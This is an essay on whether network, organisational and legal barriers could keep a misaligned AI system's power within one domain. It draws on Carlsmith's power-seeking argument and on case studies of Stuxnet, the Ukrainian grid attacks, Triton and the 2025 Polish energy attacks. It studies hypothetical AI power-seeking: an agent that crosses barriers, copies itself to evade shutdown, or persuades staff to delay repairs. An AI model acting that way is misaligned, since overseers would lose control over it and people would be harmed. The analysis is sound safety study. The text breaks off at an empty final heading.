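# Barriers that could keep an AI system's power within one domain

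## What it means for an AI system's power to stay in one domain

A misaligned AI system, one that pursues aims its makers and users did not intend, could gain power in one area without gaining it in others. It might take over a company's network, for example, or manipulate an electricity market. Engineers, managers and lawmakers already maintain many boundaries that keep trouble or influence in one area from spreading to the next. Power stations run their control rooms on separate networks, firms divide the authority to request a payment from the authority to approve it, and some laws keep banks apart from commercial companies. Whether such boundaries could also confine a misaligned AI system to the area where it first gained power is an open question in AI safety, the study of how to prevent harm from AI systems. People built most of these boundaries against human adversaries or ambitious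 companies, so the longest record of how well they work comes from those cases. Evidence about AI agents, which use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, is much more recent.

### From damage to disempowerment

Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, broke the case for concern about misaligned AI into six premises about the years up to 2070. By power he means, roughly, whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective. He gave each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

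1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks which confer power (research, strategy, hacking), that make and carry out plans, and that model what gaining power would do for those plans (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems (80%).
3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways prove much harder to build than systems that would, but that look attractive to deploy anyway (40%).
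4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than a trillion dollars of damage (65%).
5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%).
6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning roughly the destruction of humanity's long-term potential (95%).

Multiplying the figures gives about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added that his overall estimate had risen above 10%. He calls the numbers subjective and unstable.

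Barriers between areas of activity mainly affect the fifth premise. The first four figures multiply to about 13.5%, and the fifth is 40%, so on these numbers most futures with trillion-dollar failures stop short of disempowerment. Cutting the fifth figure to 20% would also halve the total.

Part of the reason for that gap is scale. Carlsmith equates a trillion dollars with about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far less than the loss of human control over everything. The other part is what he calls correction, in which people notice that a system is trying to gain power and stop it. A laboratory that sees its system try to open a Bitcoin wallet can shut the system down, but a system that has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers is far harder to remove. He finds it plausible that AI systems will steal money or seize infrastructure, that people will contain the harm, and that recalls,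 new laws and international agreements will follow. A barrier that keeps a failure inside one company or industry leaves people outside it able to respond.

Carlsmith also considers confinement directly, but briefly. People who could not remove a misaligned system might still limit its impact to "some contained domain" and share power with it. He doubts that this would last, because a system with long-term aims would keep having reasons and chances to expand. The barrier would have to hold for as long as the system existed. Some writers go further and claim that loss of control in one social system tends to spread to others.

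Even if every barrier holds, people could lose control of all the areas in which AI systems work if a separate system took over each area where it already worked. The fifth premise covers this case because it concerns all misaligned systems together. In a 2025 essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith notes that relying on AI systems to check one another could fail in this way, with each system acting independently, or because the systems team up.

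The more power an AI system seeks, the more a barrier has to withstand. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, works from the same six premises and argues that their defenders have not shown enough. Even if power would help with many goals, it does not follow that agents will pursue it, or that those who do will go as far as disempowering humanity. Thorstad writes that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. If AI systems resemble him in this, barriers would have less to withstand than the fifth premise implies. They would still have to withstand some pressure, since even a system with small aims can benefit from power in a neighboring domain.

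### Domains, barriers and routes across

A domain is an area of activity with its own means of control, such as a power grid, a payment system or a telephone market. A barrier, or firebreak, is a boundary designed to stop anyone from using power gained in one domain to gain power in another. A route across is the path by which an adversary or a firm got past a barrier, which may be a device, a password, a supplier, a person or a legal exception.

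Unlike a fire, which stops at a strip of bare ground because it runs out of fuel, a power-seeking AI system would look for a gap. Carlsmith draws the same contrast with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but does not try to spread, whereas such a system would actively work against the people trying to contain it. A barrier's record against people who tried to get through it is therefore better evidence of whether it would hold than its record against accidents.

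Many technical barriers separate information technology (IT) from operational technology (OT). IT is office and business computing, such as email, accounts and billing. OT is the computers and controllers that run physical equipment. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announcing the third revision of its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*, describes OT as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment, or that manage devices which do. An intruder in IT can read email and empty accounts, while an intruder in OT can operate physical equipment, for example by opening a valve.

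The most complete technical barrier is an air gap, the absence of any network connection between a protected system and other networks. A less drastic barrier is segmentation, in which engineers divide a network into zones and allow only listed traffic between them. For example, a plant can send meter readings to the billing office, but the office cannot send commands back. Malware can still cross an air gap by other paths, as Stuxnet did to reach controllers at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. The trade publication Industrial Cyber, in *NIST SP 800-82 guidance recognizes importance of bringing about cybersecurity to OT*, describes self-contained, air-gapped networks as a traditional protection that is no longer realistic, because companies connect their systems to improve productivity.

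Organisational barriers divide people and permissions. For example, one group of staff runs a plant and another sells its output. Each group has its own accounts, and neither has authority to give the other orders. This barrier works only as long as people refuse improper requests, and a shared password or a hurried manager can undo it.

Legal barriers limit what companies may own or do. Under structural separation, two kinds of business must be in different companies, or in separately run units of one company. A licence permits a named activity under certain conditions, and the authority that issued it can usually revoke it. A line-of-business restriction is a legal order that confines a company to named activities. These barriers work because courts and regulators can punish a company that crosses them, but they don't physically prevent it from doing so. A company that wants to cross one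 will often look first for an exception in the wording.

All of these limit where a system's power reaches without reducing its abilities. Carlsmith treats limits on ability as a separate method. A system skilled at one kind of scientific research, but not at hacking, persuasion or military strategy, seems to him about as useful for curing cancer as a system skilled at everything, and much less dangerous. But he also expects pressure toward broadly skilled systems, because general training may be the most efficient way to get good performance on particular tasks. A general-purpose model is a single trained AI model that people can use in many domains, and it keeps its other abilities when a company gives it a narrow job.

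### Options and incentives

Besides shaping an AI system's aims or limiting its abilities, its makers can control its circumstances, which Carlsmith divides into options and incentives. Options are what the system could do if it tried. Running it on a computer without internet access, for example, rules out certain kinds of hacking. Incentives determine which of the remaining options make sense given the system's objectives. A system that could impersonate a person might not do so because detection is likely and would set back those objectives.

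Carlsmith gives the example of an employer and a contractor named Bob. Each wants money for himself, but this need not cause trouble, and the employer does not have to improve Bob's character first. The employer pays Bob for his work, does not give him access to the company bank account, and counts on social and legal penalties to deter him from stealing even if he could. Carlsmith points out that human society relies heavily on such arrangements, which is a good reason to look at how they have performed.

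Some barriers, such as air gaps, limit an actor's options, while others, such as the threat of a fine, change its incentives. Separate accounts do some of both, because they block requests and record who made them. Barriers that rely on incentives seem harder to apply to AI. A fine on a company doesn't deter the company's AI agent unless the loss affects something the agent is pursuing. Legal barriers may therefore work mostly through the people who decide which systems to connect, because those people have something to lose.

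The 2025 essay describes the choice in more detail. An agent compares its best legitimate option with its best illegitimate one. The value of the illegitimate option depends on what the agent would gain, what it would have to do along the way, how likely it is to succeed and what would happen if it failed. Carlsmith applies this to an employee who is thinking of hacking her company's payment system. A barrier can therefore be useful even if it can be crossed, because the agent may prefer the legitimate option if crossing is slow, conspicuous or poorly rewarded. This reasoning breaks down for a system so far ahead of everyone that it could take over the world easily and by many different methods. Such a system would have little reason to worry about failure and could choose a method that didn't trigger its own inhibitions.

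If Bob were a better hacker, he might get into the bank account without his employer knowing, and if he were better at avoiding detection, the penalties would deter him less. Carlsmith concludes that security, monitoring and enforcement have to scale with the capabilities of the most advanced systems, possibly with help from other AI systems. So if a barrier has kept human intruders out for thirty years, that is evidence that it can stop intruders of similar skill, but much weaker evidence that it can stop a more capable one.

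An AI system's usefulness can also weaken a barrier. Carlsmith imagines chimpanzees that scientists have engineered to be smarter than people, confined to a laboratory and working for food and entertainment. Once the chimpanzees can design vaccines or win a senate race for their users, people outside the laboratory will push to use them, and each new use will give the chimpanzees more influence beyond it, even if none of them escapes.

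### An agent that trades electricity

Suppose a utility owns power stations, runs the local grid and uses an AI agent to trade electricity for profit. The agent reads forecasts and market prices and submits bids, all within IT. The grid's switches and protective equipment belong to OT, and a control room manages them. The price of electricity depends on how much is available at a given place and hour, so it can rise sharply when a power station shuts down or a line goes out of service. An agent that had bought beforehand would profit. Influence over the grid and early knowledge of which line is due for repair would therefore both help the agent make money, even if it has no larger ambition.

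Carlsmith lists automated infrastructure, electrical grids included, among the things a misaligned system might use to gain power, along with money and hacking. He adds that infrastructure which depends on human labour is harder for such a system to control. For the trading agent to open a switch on the grid by itself, it would have to get past:

- its own permissions, which let it submit bids up to a spending limit and do nothing else;
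- the segmentation between the office network and the control network, or an air gap if the utility has kept one;
- the accounts of the control-room staff, and any rule that a second operator must confirm a switching order.

Suppose also that the law requires the utility to run its grid and its trading as separate units that share neither staff nor unpublished news of outages, and that its trading licence forbids market manipulation. These rules would give the utility a reason to maintain the other barriers and give a regulator grounds to act after a breach, but they would not stop the command from reaching the switch.

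The agent has easier ways around the barrier than opening a switch. It could learn of an outage early from one careless email sent by somebody in the control room. It might be able to delay a repair just by sending a persuasive message to the right manager, which the air gap would not prevent. The utility might also remove the barrier itself. If the agent trades well, somebody will propose giving it live data from the grid, and later the authority to adjust a power station's output, with a sound business case both times.

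The same four questions apply to cases as different as malware in an enrichment plant and a telephone company that wants to enter a new market: what the barrier separated, who tried to cross it, what route they took, and what limited the damage. The limit on the damage matters as much as the route, because a crossing that operators notice within the hour and reverse by hand is quite different from one they cannot undo at all. Whatever limited the damage may have had nothing to do with the barrier, since sometimes the attacker simply stopped.

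## The air gap at Natanz and the malware that crossed it

An air gap stops an intruder in another city from logging in, guessing passwords or sending commands. But people still have to run and repair the protected system, and several things go on crossing the boundary:

- USB sticks and other removable media, which staff use to move files in and out;
- maintenance laptops, which engineers plug into equipment to program it or look for faults;
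- contractors, who bring their own laptops and drives and also work for other clients;
- software updates, which somebody has to download elsewhere and carry in;
- parts with built-in radios, such as a meter that reports to its manufacturer over the mobile phone network.

A working radio connects the system to a network, so the air gap no longer exists, even if nobody at the plant has noticed. The laptops matter because engineers use them to program industrial controllers, the small computers that operate valves and motors. Langner (2013) explains in *To Kill a Centrifuge* that controllers have no screen or keyboard, so engineers write the program on an ordinary Windows computer, often a laptop, and then load it onto the controller. Anyone who infects the laptop can reach a controller that has never been on a network.

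Plants that need to send data out of an isolated network without letting anything back in can use a data diode, a link that physically carries signals in only one direction. For example, one end of an optical fibre may have only a transmitter and the other end only a receiver. This is stricter than segmenting a network with software rules, which an administrator can change. Organisations that guard secrets may point the diode inwards instead, so that documents can enter but nothing can leave by the same link. Malware can still arrive inside a document, although its makers can't use the link to retrieve the data it collects. Neither arrangement stops someone from carrying malware or data across the gap on a USB stick.

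### How the malware got into the plant

The best-known crossing of an air gap took place at Natanz, where Iran enriched uranium in thousands of gas centrifuges. Pipes joined the centrifuges into groups of 164, called cascades. Iran's model, the IR-1, was an old design that often broke. According to Langner, a protection system kept the plant running by closing valves around any centrifuge that began to vibrate, so that engineers could replace it while the others kept spinning. Albright, Brannan and Walrond write in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (2010) that the plant's control systems had no connection to the internet.

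A Belarusian antivirus company reported the malware, now called Stuxnet, in June 2010. Most experts think the United States and Israel built it together, but neither country has acknowledged this, according to Iran International's *New Revelations Shed More Light On Sabotage Of Iran Nuclear Program*.

Stuxnet had been in use for some years by then. *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, describes an early version that somebody submitted to a malware-scanning service in November 2007 and that may have been in development two years earlier. It spread only inside project files for the Siemens software that engineers use to program controllers. Langner concludes that somebody must have installed it directly on an engineer's computer or passed on an infected file, perhaps on a USB stick. The 2009 and 2010 versions could also copy themselves across local networks, and from USB sticks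 to computers without the Siemens software. Langner suggests that the attackers had lost access to the computers of authorised staff or now needed to reach equipment that other contractors maintained.

The later versions could be traced because each copy kept a list of the computers it had infected. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011) traced about 12,000 infections back to ten initial ones at five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. One version infected its first computer only 12 hours after its makers compiled it. For the last step, the dossier proposes, as explicit speculation, that a contractor or insider brought the malware in and that a removable drive carried it to an offline programming computer.

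Dutch journalists later reported that a human agent had carried the malware in. According to NL Times' *Netherlands played crucial role in sabotaging Iran's nuclear program* (2019), the newspaper de Volkskrant found that the Dutch intelligence service AIVD had recruited an Iranian engineer who entered the plant several times as a technician. He gathered information about its computers and, around September 2007, brought in a USB stick. The newspaper later identified the agent instead as Erik van Sabben, a Dutch engineer who died in a motorbike crash near his home in Dubai two years after the mission, according to Dutch News' *Dutch engineer carried out Iranian nuclear sabotage* (2024). De Volkskrant had interviewed dozens of people, including 19 who worked for the Dutch security services. According to Cyber Daily's *Dutch engineer revealed as Stuxnet agent* (2024), neither van Sabben nor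 the AIVD knew exactly what the operation involved.

What he carried is disputed. Hackread's *Dutch Intel Agent Deployed Stuxnet via Water Pump to Disable Iran's Nukes* says it was a water pump, but Langner told the trade publication SecurityWeek that "a water pump cannot carry a copy of Stuxnet". Delivery by hand in 2007 would fit the early version, which had few ways to spread by itself. Still, this account depends largely on what intelligence sources told one newspaper.

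### Closed valves and altered speeds

The early version attacked valves, but first it checked that it had found the right plant by reading the labels engineers had given each device. McDonald and colleagues found that it looked for labels naming a type of device, a module from A21 to A28, a cascade and a position within the cascade. Published descriptions of Natanz mention modules A24, A26 and A28. The malware was also written for 164 centrifuges arranged in 15 stages of particular sizes, and it waited until the plant had been running steadily, which could take about a month.

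The malware then recorded 21 seconds of sensor readings and played them back in a loop, so that operators in the control room saw a normal process. Meanwhile it closed valves at both ends of the cascade. Uranium gas kept flowing in but could not get out, and the rising pressure stressed the spinning rotors. Langner thinks the malware also miscalibrated the pressure sensors to keep the relief valves shut. It seems to have monitored the centrifuges closely so it could stop before they all failed together, which would have been easy to investigate. He infers that the attackers wanted rotors to wear out early and leave Iran's engineers puzzled. McDonald and colleagues could not tell whether this attack succeeded.

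In 2009 the attackers switched to targeting rotor speed. The new version looked for frequency converters, the power supplies that set a motor's speed, made by one Finnish and one Iranian company. It also checked that they were running between 807 and 1,210 hertz. Falliere and colleagues conclude that the malware monitored the converters for about 13 days, then set them to 1,410 hertz for 15 minutes. About 27 days later it set them to 2 hertz and then to 1,064 hertz, over 50 minutes. It repeated this cycle with about 27 days between attacks. Albright and colleagues calculate that an IR-1 rotor would probably fly apart at 1,410 hertz, but note that the motors may not have reached that speed before the attack ended.

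Many accounts combine the two attacks. Aanonsen (2025), in *The technopolitics of cybersecurity*, for example, writes that operators saw old recordings while the speeds changed. Langner calls this the most common technical misconception about Stuxnet. Only the valve attack used the recording. In the speed attack, the malware suspended the controller's normal program, so the speed values in its memory stopped updating. A screen that read those values would have shown the speed from before the attack, and this would have looked right because the speed was supposed to be constant. Langner adds that staff might have heard the change if they had taken off their ear protection.

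The malware also hid its changes from engineers. If they read a controller's program through an infected computer, Stuxnet showed them a clean copy of the altered sections.

### How much damage it did

Iran removed and replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, according to Albright and colleagues. That was over a tenth of the 8,692 installed at the peak. By February 2010, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency had found 11 of the 18 cascades in module A26 disconnected. Iran's president at the time, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, admitted that hostile software had caused problems in "a limited number of our centrifuges".

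It is less certain that Stuxnet broke all 1,000 centrifuges. Up to a tenth of the plant's centrifuges could fail in an ordinary year, and module A26 may have had badly made parts. Albright and colleagues could not confirm that the plant used the frequency converters that Stuxnet looked for. They call the malware a reasonable explanation for the damage but do not claim to have proved it. Langner notes that outsiders have no information on how many controllers it infected.

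Estimates of the delay vary even more. Langner puts it at two years. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, estimated two to three years, according to the book chapter *Strategic Cyber Effects*. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, calls the evidence of any effect circumstantial and argues that the 2009 version may even have benefited Iran. The political scientist Jon Lindsay, quoted by the Cato Institute, says the malware caused "only a temporary slow-down" at best.

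The production figures do not settle whether Stuxnet slowed Iran's uranium enrichment. Output of enriched uranium rose between November 2009 and February 2010, while the centrifuges were failing, though it stayed well below what the machines should have produced. The Cato Institute reports that Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. The stockpile might have grown faster without Stuxnet, but nobody has shown by how much.

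Once the malware was inside, the air gap did little to limit the damage. The damage was limited more by Iran's stock of spare centrifuges, about 5,000 in the summer of 2010 by Langner's count, and by the attackers' choice to cause gradual wear. Langner estimates that even destroying every operating centrifuge at once would have delayed the program by two years at most.

### What the attackers had to do because of the gap

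The attackers had no connection to the controllers, so they could not direct the sabotage remotely and had to build every step into the malware before releasing it. To do this, they needed to know in advance what equipment the plant used and how it would behave. Falliere and colleagues estimate that the work may have taken five to ten core developers about six months, besides testers and managers. They believe the attackers needed the plant's design documents and a copy of its control equipment. Langner goes further and concludes that the attackers must have tested the malware on a working cascade filled with real uranium gas. Software that could analyze the plant after arriving would have needed less of this preparation.

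The malware was hard to adapt. Langner notes that Iran later changed the number of centrifuges and stages in a cascade, which alone would have made the valve attack useless. New versions could spread between infected computers inside an isolated network, but someone first had to bring a copy in. The attackers also could not call off the sabotage, because they had no way to remove the malicious code from controllers already infected.

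De Volkskrant reported that Hayden had told one of its sources that Stuxnet cost between $1 billion and $2 billion to develop. Two security researchers, Costin Raiu and Mikko Hypponen, doubted the figure, according to SecurityWeek. According to a summary by Harvard's Belfer Center of an article in *International Security*, the attack probably cost the attackers more than it cost the defenders.

The air gap accounts for only part of that cost. The attackers also wanted to stay hidden and to make the failures look like ordinary faults, which would have been difficult at a connected plant too. Crossing the air gap may have been fairly cheap. Langner writes that the attackers avoided the plant's defences by infecting contractors' computers, which were less secure. The contractors then carried the malware in without knowing it, and the guards had no reason to stop them.

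Stuxnet spread far beyond Natanz through the same habits. By late September 2010 Falliere and colleagues had counted about 100,000 infected computers, some 60% of them in Iran, and had seen infections from more than 155 countries. Langner thinks that contractors took the malware to other clients, and that it then spread abroad through remote connections between trusted networks. He rejects the popular story that a programming error let it escape when an engineer connected a laptop to an infected controller, because the code on the controllers contained nothing that could infect a laptop. Most of the infected computers had nothing to do with centrifuges, and the sabotage code was meant to run only where it found matching equipment, so Stuxnet infected far more places than it could damage.

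### Other malware for isolated networks

Spies have used similar methods for years. In 2021 the security company ESET reviewed 17 sets of malware that had appeared over 15 years, all built for air-gapped networks. SecurityWeek reports that all 17 used USB drives and targeted Windows, and that four emerged in 2020.

*Jumping the air gap* (Dorais-Joncas and Muñoz, 2022) counts only malware that provides a hidden offline channel between the isolated system and the attacker. A USB drive can serve as this channel if people use it on both sides of the gap. Malware on an internet-connected computer puts instructions on the drive, and malware on the isolated computer reads them and copies stolen files onto the drive. The attacker receives the files the next time somebody plugs the drive into the connected computer. An exchange that would take a moment over the internet can take days or weeks this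 way, and communication stops if people stop moving the drive.

In October 2024, ESET reported that a group researchers call GoldenJackal had also used USB drives to steal sensitive information from air-gapped government systems in Europe at least three times, according to TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack*.

All 17 cases that ESET counted used USB drives, so that route deserves the most attention. A site can block it by keeping untrusted drives away from its isolated computers. The cases do not give a failure rate for air gaps, because ESET could count only the malware that somebody had found, and nobody knows how many attackers failed or chose an easier target.

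University laboratories have demonstrated more exotic ways to get data out of an isolated computer. Malware can vary the noise of a fan, blink an indicator light or make a cable give off faint radio signals, and a nearby receiver can decode the result. WeLiveSecurity (2021), ESET's research site, noted that none of these techniques had appeared in a publicly disclosed attack. They also require malware to be on the isolated computer already, so an attacker must first get it across the gap another way.

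### Whether the air gap is a myth

Some security specialists call the air gap a myth. They may mean that plants that claim to have one are usually connected to something, or that a real air gap does not keep out a determined attacker. Industrial Cyber's doubts about self-contained networks concern hidden or deliberate connections. Natanz, however, is evidence that attackers can cross a real gap.

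The malware that reached the control systems at Natanz probably did cross an air gap. Albright and colleagues state that the systems had no internet connection, and McDonald and colleagues, who had only the malware to go on, call the target network "likely isolated". The malware's design also suggests isolation, because its makers had little reason to build in the entire sabotage program, or a way to pass updates between computers inside the plant, if they expected to have a connection. In other cases, a system believed to be isolated has no air gap to cross. For example, a factory's managers may not know that a supplier has installed a modem to check a machine remotely, and an intruder could come in through it.

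Langner says that people who proposed air gaps, antivirus software and security patches as remedies after Stuxnet had misunderstood the attack. The air gap at Natanz was not enough, since the malware crossed it. But without it, the attackers could have used a live connection to watch the plant, change their instructions when Iran changed its cascades, and call off the attack. In ESET's announcement of its review, its researcher Alexis Dorais-Joncas similarly says that isolation adds protection but is "not a silver bullet".

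A real air gap can also disappear without anyone deciding to remove it. Langner describes contractors who use remote connections to reach networks that their owners still think of as local. To find these connections, a plant has to inspect its equipment and its suppliers' arrangements, and repeat the inspection whenever either changes. It also has to control what people carry in and plug into its machines, because finding every remote connection will not stop infected USB sticks.

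## Separated control networks under attack in Ukraine, Saudi Arabia and Poland

Many plants use segmentation instead of an air gap because they need some outside connections. For example, engineers want to look into a fault at night without driving to the site, and a turbine's manufacturer often monitors it from another country. Since 2015, attackers have got past segmentation at power companies, a petrochemical plant and a heating plant, and in most of these cases investigators have published at least part of the attackers' route.

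### Levels, zones and perimeters

Many engineers start from the Purdue model, which researchers at Purdue University in Indiana developed in the early 1990s. It sorts equipment by its distance from the physical process:

- Level 0 is the process itself, with its pumps, circuit breakers and sensors.
- Level 1 holds the controllers that read the sensors and operate the pumps and breakers.
- Level 2 holds the screens and computers from which operators supervise the controllers.
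- Level 3 holds systems for the whole site, such as production schedules and records.
- Levels 4 and 5 are the business network and its links to the outside world.

Equipment should exchange data only with the levels next to its own, so that an infected computer in the billing office can't send a command straight to a pump. An intruder has to take over one machine after another, and risks discovery each time.

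Engineers usually put a buffer zone, called a demilitarised zone, between levels 3 and 4, where OT meets IT. A firewall on each side lets through only the traffic its rules allow, and no connection runs straight across. For example, a computer on the control side copies production figures to a server in the buffer zone, where office staff read them. An engineer working from home first logs in to a jump host, a computer in the buffer zone, with a password and a second proof of identity such as a code from her phone. She can open a session on the control network only from there.

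The international standard IEC 62443 divides a plant by how much protection each part needs. The owner groups equipment with similar needs into zones and lists all the channels between them, which the standard calls conduits. For example, a safety controller and an ordinary process controller both belong to level 1 of the Purdue model, but the owner can put them in separate zones because losing the safety controller could be far worse. Each zone also has a target security level. Security level 1 protects against accidental misuse, and security level 4 protects against skilled attackers with large resources.

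Operators of the high-voltage grid in the United States and much of Canada are legally required to separate their control networks. Under rules written by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), they must draw an electronic security perimeter around important control systems and pass outside traffic through identified access points. Remote users must go through an intermediate computer and prove their identity in more than one way. The rules mostly leave out the local networks that deliver power to homes. After the first Ukrainian attack, SANS, a security training institute, noted that the rules would rarely have covered facilities like those attacked had they been in the United States.

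Most of these divisions depend on software settings. *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, advises plants to use a data diode instead of relying on "read only" settings if they only need to send data out.

### Ukraine, 2015: opening the breakers from the control room's own screens

In the spring of 2015, staff at Ukrainian electricity distribution companies received emails with Word and Excel files attached. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by SANS and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, reconstructs what followed. The files asked readers to enable macros, which are small programs inside documents, and enabling them installed malware called BlackEnergy 3. The attackers then collected passwords on the business network and took over the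 systems that manage accounts, until they could pass as authorised users.

They found, among other things, virtual private networks (VPNs), encrypted links that let staff reach the control network from elsewhere. Logging in appears to have required a username and password but no second proof of identity. The attackers seem to have been in the companies' systems for at least six months, and apparently nobody was continually monitoring the control networks.

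On the afternoon of 23 December, the attackers opened circuit breakers with the companies' own control software, using the same screens as the operators. According to CISA, several people did this remotely, at three companies, within 30 minutes of each other. At least 27 substations went offline and about 225,000 customers lost power. E-ISAC and SANS stress that no malware caused the outage directly. BlackEnergy gave the attackers access, and a program called KillDisk erased computers afterwards.

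The attackers also tried to slow the repair. They locked operators out of their workstations and corrupted the converters that carried commands to the substations, so even a working control room could not have closed the breakers remotely. At one or more companies they scheduled the backup power supplies to switch off, and they flooded a call centre with thousands of calls. CyOTE (2025), a case study from Idaho National Laboratory, adds that one of the backup supplies fed the telephone system, which made it much harder for responders to communicate with each other.

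The companies took their control systems offline and sent engineers to work the substations by hand. Power was back within six hours, because a person at a substation could still close a breaker without the control room and the attackers had done little damage to the grid itself. Switching to local control also stopped the attackers from opening the same breakers again. But it left all three companies running with restrictions, which were still in place when the US government published its account two months after the attack.

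E-ISAC and SANS rate the effect on Ukraine's power system as low because only a small share of the country's customers lost power, and only for a few hours. They recommend two-factor authentication for remote access, but expect attackers to adapt. They also suggest limiting what each workstation can do. If one workstation could operate only the eastern breakers and another only the western ones, an intruder who took over the first could not black out the west.

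The US team based its account on interviews and could not independently review the technical evidence. The SANS team saw some of it and considers a cyberattack the confirmed cause of the outages. The US government attributed the attack to Russian state actors in a 2021 update to CISA's alert.

### Ukraine, 2016: malware that could send the commands itself

The second attack, late on 17 December 2016, cut power from a single high-voltage substation near Kyiv. MIT Technology Review's *A Hack Used to Plunge Ukraine Into Darkness* says a fifth of the city lost power. According to OT Security Notes (2026), a set of teaching notes, the attack cut off about 200 megawatts of load for an hour. Ukrenergo, the grid operator, said at the time that its staff had switched to manual control and restored full supply in about an hour and a quarter.

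In 2017 the security companies ESET and Dragos published analyses of malware that ESET named Industroyer and Dragos named CrashOverride. It could open breakers without a person operating it, because it used the same protocols as the grid's own equipment. E-ISAC and SANS's *Modular ICS Malware* (2017) reports that it had two built-in activation dates, 17 and 20 December 2016, and that a second component was set to start erasing files an hour or two later. Attackers who had prepared the malware properly would not have needed a live connection when the breakers opened.

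The route from Ukrenergo's office network to its controls is not public. The malware contained the internal address of a server that would relay its messages out of the network, which suggests that its makers had already explored the target. E-ISAC and SANS say it could have run in the control centre, the communications network or the substation. They rate the claim that this malware caused the blackout as only "possibly true", because Ukrenergo had not confirmed finding it. Dragos, however, had called its use confirmed.

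The blackout may have been only the first step. Dragos later concluded that the malware had also tried, and failed, to disable protective relays, which disconnect equipment when the current becomes dangerous. According to SecurityWeek, Joe Slowik, the Dragos researcher who made this reassessment, believes the attackers wanted a wider outage and physical destruction. Quick manual recovery had limited the damage in 2015. Slowik thinks the attackers were counting on crews to hurry to restore power by hand again, this time onto lines that had lost their protection.

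### Saudi Arabia, 2017: the safety controller and its key

A petrochemical plant has two sets of controllers. One runs the process, and the other, part of the safety system, shuts the plant down if a pressure or temperature passes a set limit. Engineers keep the two separate because a shared weakness could disable both at once, which they call a common-cause failure. An attacker who wants to cause an explosion or a gas release would normally have to defeat both systems.

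In 2017 attackers reached the safety controllers of a plant in Saudi Arabia. That December Mandiant, the security firm that investigated, reported that the attackers had gained remote access to an engineering workstation used to program the controllers. From there they tried to install malware, now called Triton, that could change what the controllers did. Engineers needed a link between the workstation and the controllers to maintain the system, and that link also gave the attackers a way in.

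The controllers were Triconex models made by Schneider Electric, and each had a physical key switch on the front. Engineers are supposed to turn the key to "program" only while loading new software, then back to "run", where the controller should refuse changes sent over the network. Investigators found that somebody had left the switch in the program position. If it had been in the run position, the attackers would probably have needed someone at the cabinet to turn it. But Triton was designed to keep its access once installed, whatever the key's position.

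A fault in the attackers' own work led to the discovery of their malware. Each controller runs its program on three processors and compares the results. After the attackers' changes, the processors failed a check against one another, and the controllers went into their safe state, which shut the plant down. Investigators called in after this shutdown, in August, found the malware, which an earlier shutdown in June had not led anyone to find. Mandiant judged that the attackers had not meant to stop the plant and were probably working towards physical damage.

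The US Treasury sanctioned a Russian government research institute in 2020 for its part in the attack. In 2022, US prosecutors unsealed charges against one of the institute's employees, who they say caused two emergency shutdowns, but no court has tested the charges.

### Poland, December 2025: thirty farms and two heating plants

On 29 December 2025, during snow and low temperatures in Poland, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms, two combined heat and power plants, and a manufacturing company. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, one of Poland's national incident-response teams, compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was to destroy.

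At each farm, the attackers hit the substation that connects it to the grid. A single device there served as both firewall and VPN gateway. Its login page was open to the internet and did not require multi-factor authentication, and some of the devices had known security flaws for long periods. Companies in the industry often use the same accounts and passwords at many sites, so one stolen password may have given the attackers access to several.

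The equipment behind the gateway was often divided into subnetworks. But the attackers had administrator rights on the device that separated the subnetworks, and probably used those rights to obtain an account that could reach all of them. CERT Polska notes that even without such an account, the attackers could have changed the device's settings to give themselves the same access.

Most of the equipment behind it still had its factory passwords. The attackers worked through it one address at a time, at least partly with automated tools:

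- At most of the farms they loaded corrupted software onto the Hitachi controllers through which the grid company monitors and operates the substation, and these then restarted endlessly.
- At farms with controllers from the Polish maker Mikronika, they deleted the files.
- In two cases they disabled protective relays.
- At every farm they reset the devices that connect older equipment to the network, then changed the passwords and addresses so that repair would take longer.

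The attackers also wiped some of the computers that operators use on site. They tried to break into one that didn't have the default password, but failed and left it undamaged.

The farms kept generating electricity, but the grid companies could no longer monitor or control the substations remotely. The attackers also had enough access to interrupt generation. According to CERT Polska, losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time.

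Another boundary protected the grid companies, which typically require messages between a farm's substation and their own control systems to pass over a serial link. This simple connection carries little besides telecontrol messages, so an intruder at the farm can't use it to browse the grid company's network. CERT Polska describes no intrusion into the grid companies' control systems, but it doesn't say whether the attackers tried.

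#### The larger heating plant

The larger of the two heating plants supplies almost half a million customers. Attackers were in its network between March and July 2025 and were particularly interested in machines with "scada" (a common abbreviation for industrial control software) in their names. CERT Polska could not fully confirm that the same attackers returned in the autumn.

The plant used jump hosts, as good practice recommends, but the VPN gateway stored the login details for some of them. An intruder who got into the gateway could therefore open a session on a jump host without another password. The attackers later copied the database of all the organisation's accounts.

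On 29 December the attackers tried to run a program across the network that would overwrite files. The plant's computers had security software that was not part of the division between networks. It detected changes to its decoy files and stopped the program on more than 100 machines. A revised version failed the same day. The attackers overwrote data on the disks of at least one server, but heat continued to flow.

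At the manufacturing company, the attackers used a different file-destroying program, and CERT Polska thinks a language model wrote most of it. Its method was much slower than overwriting whole files, though it looked faster.

#### The smaller heating plant

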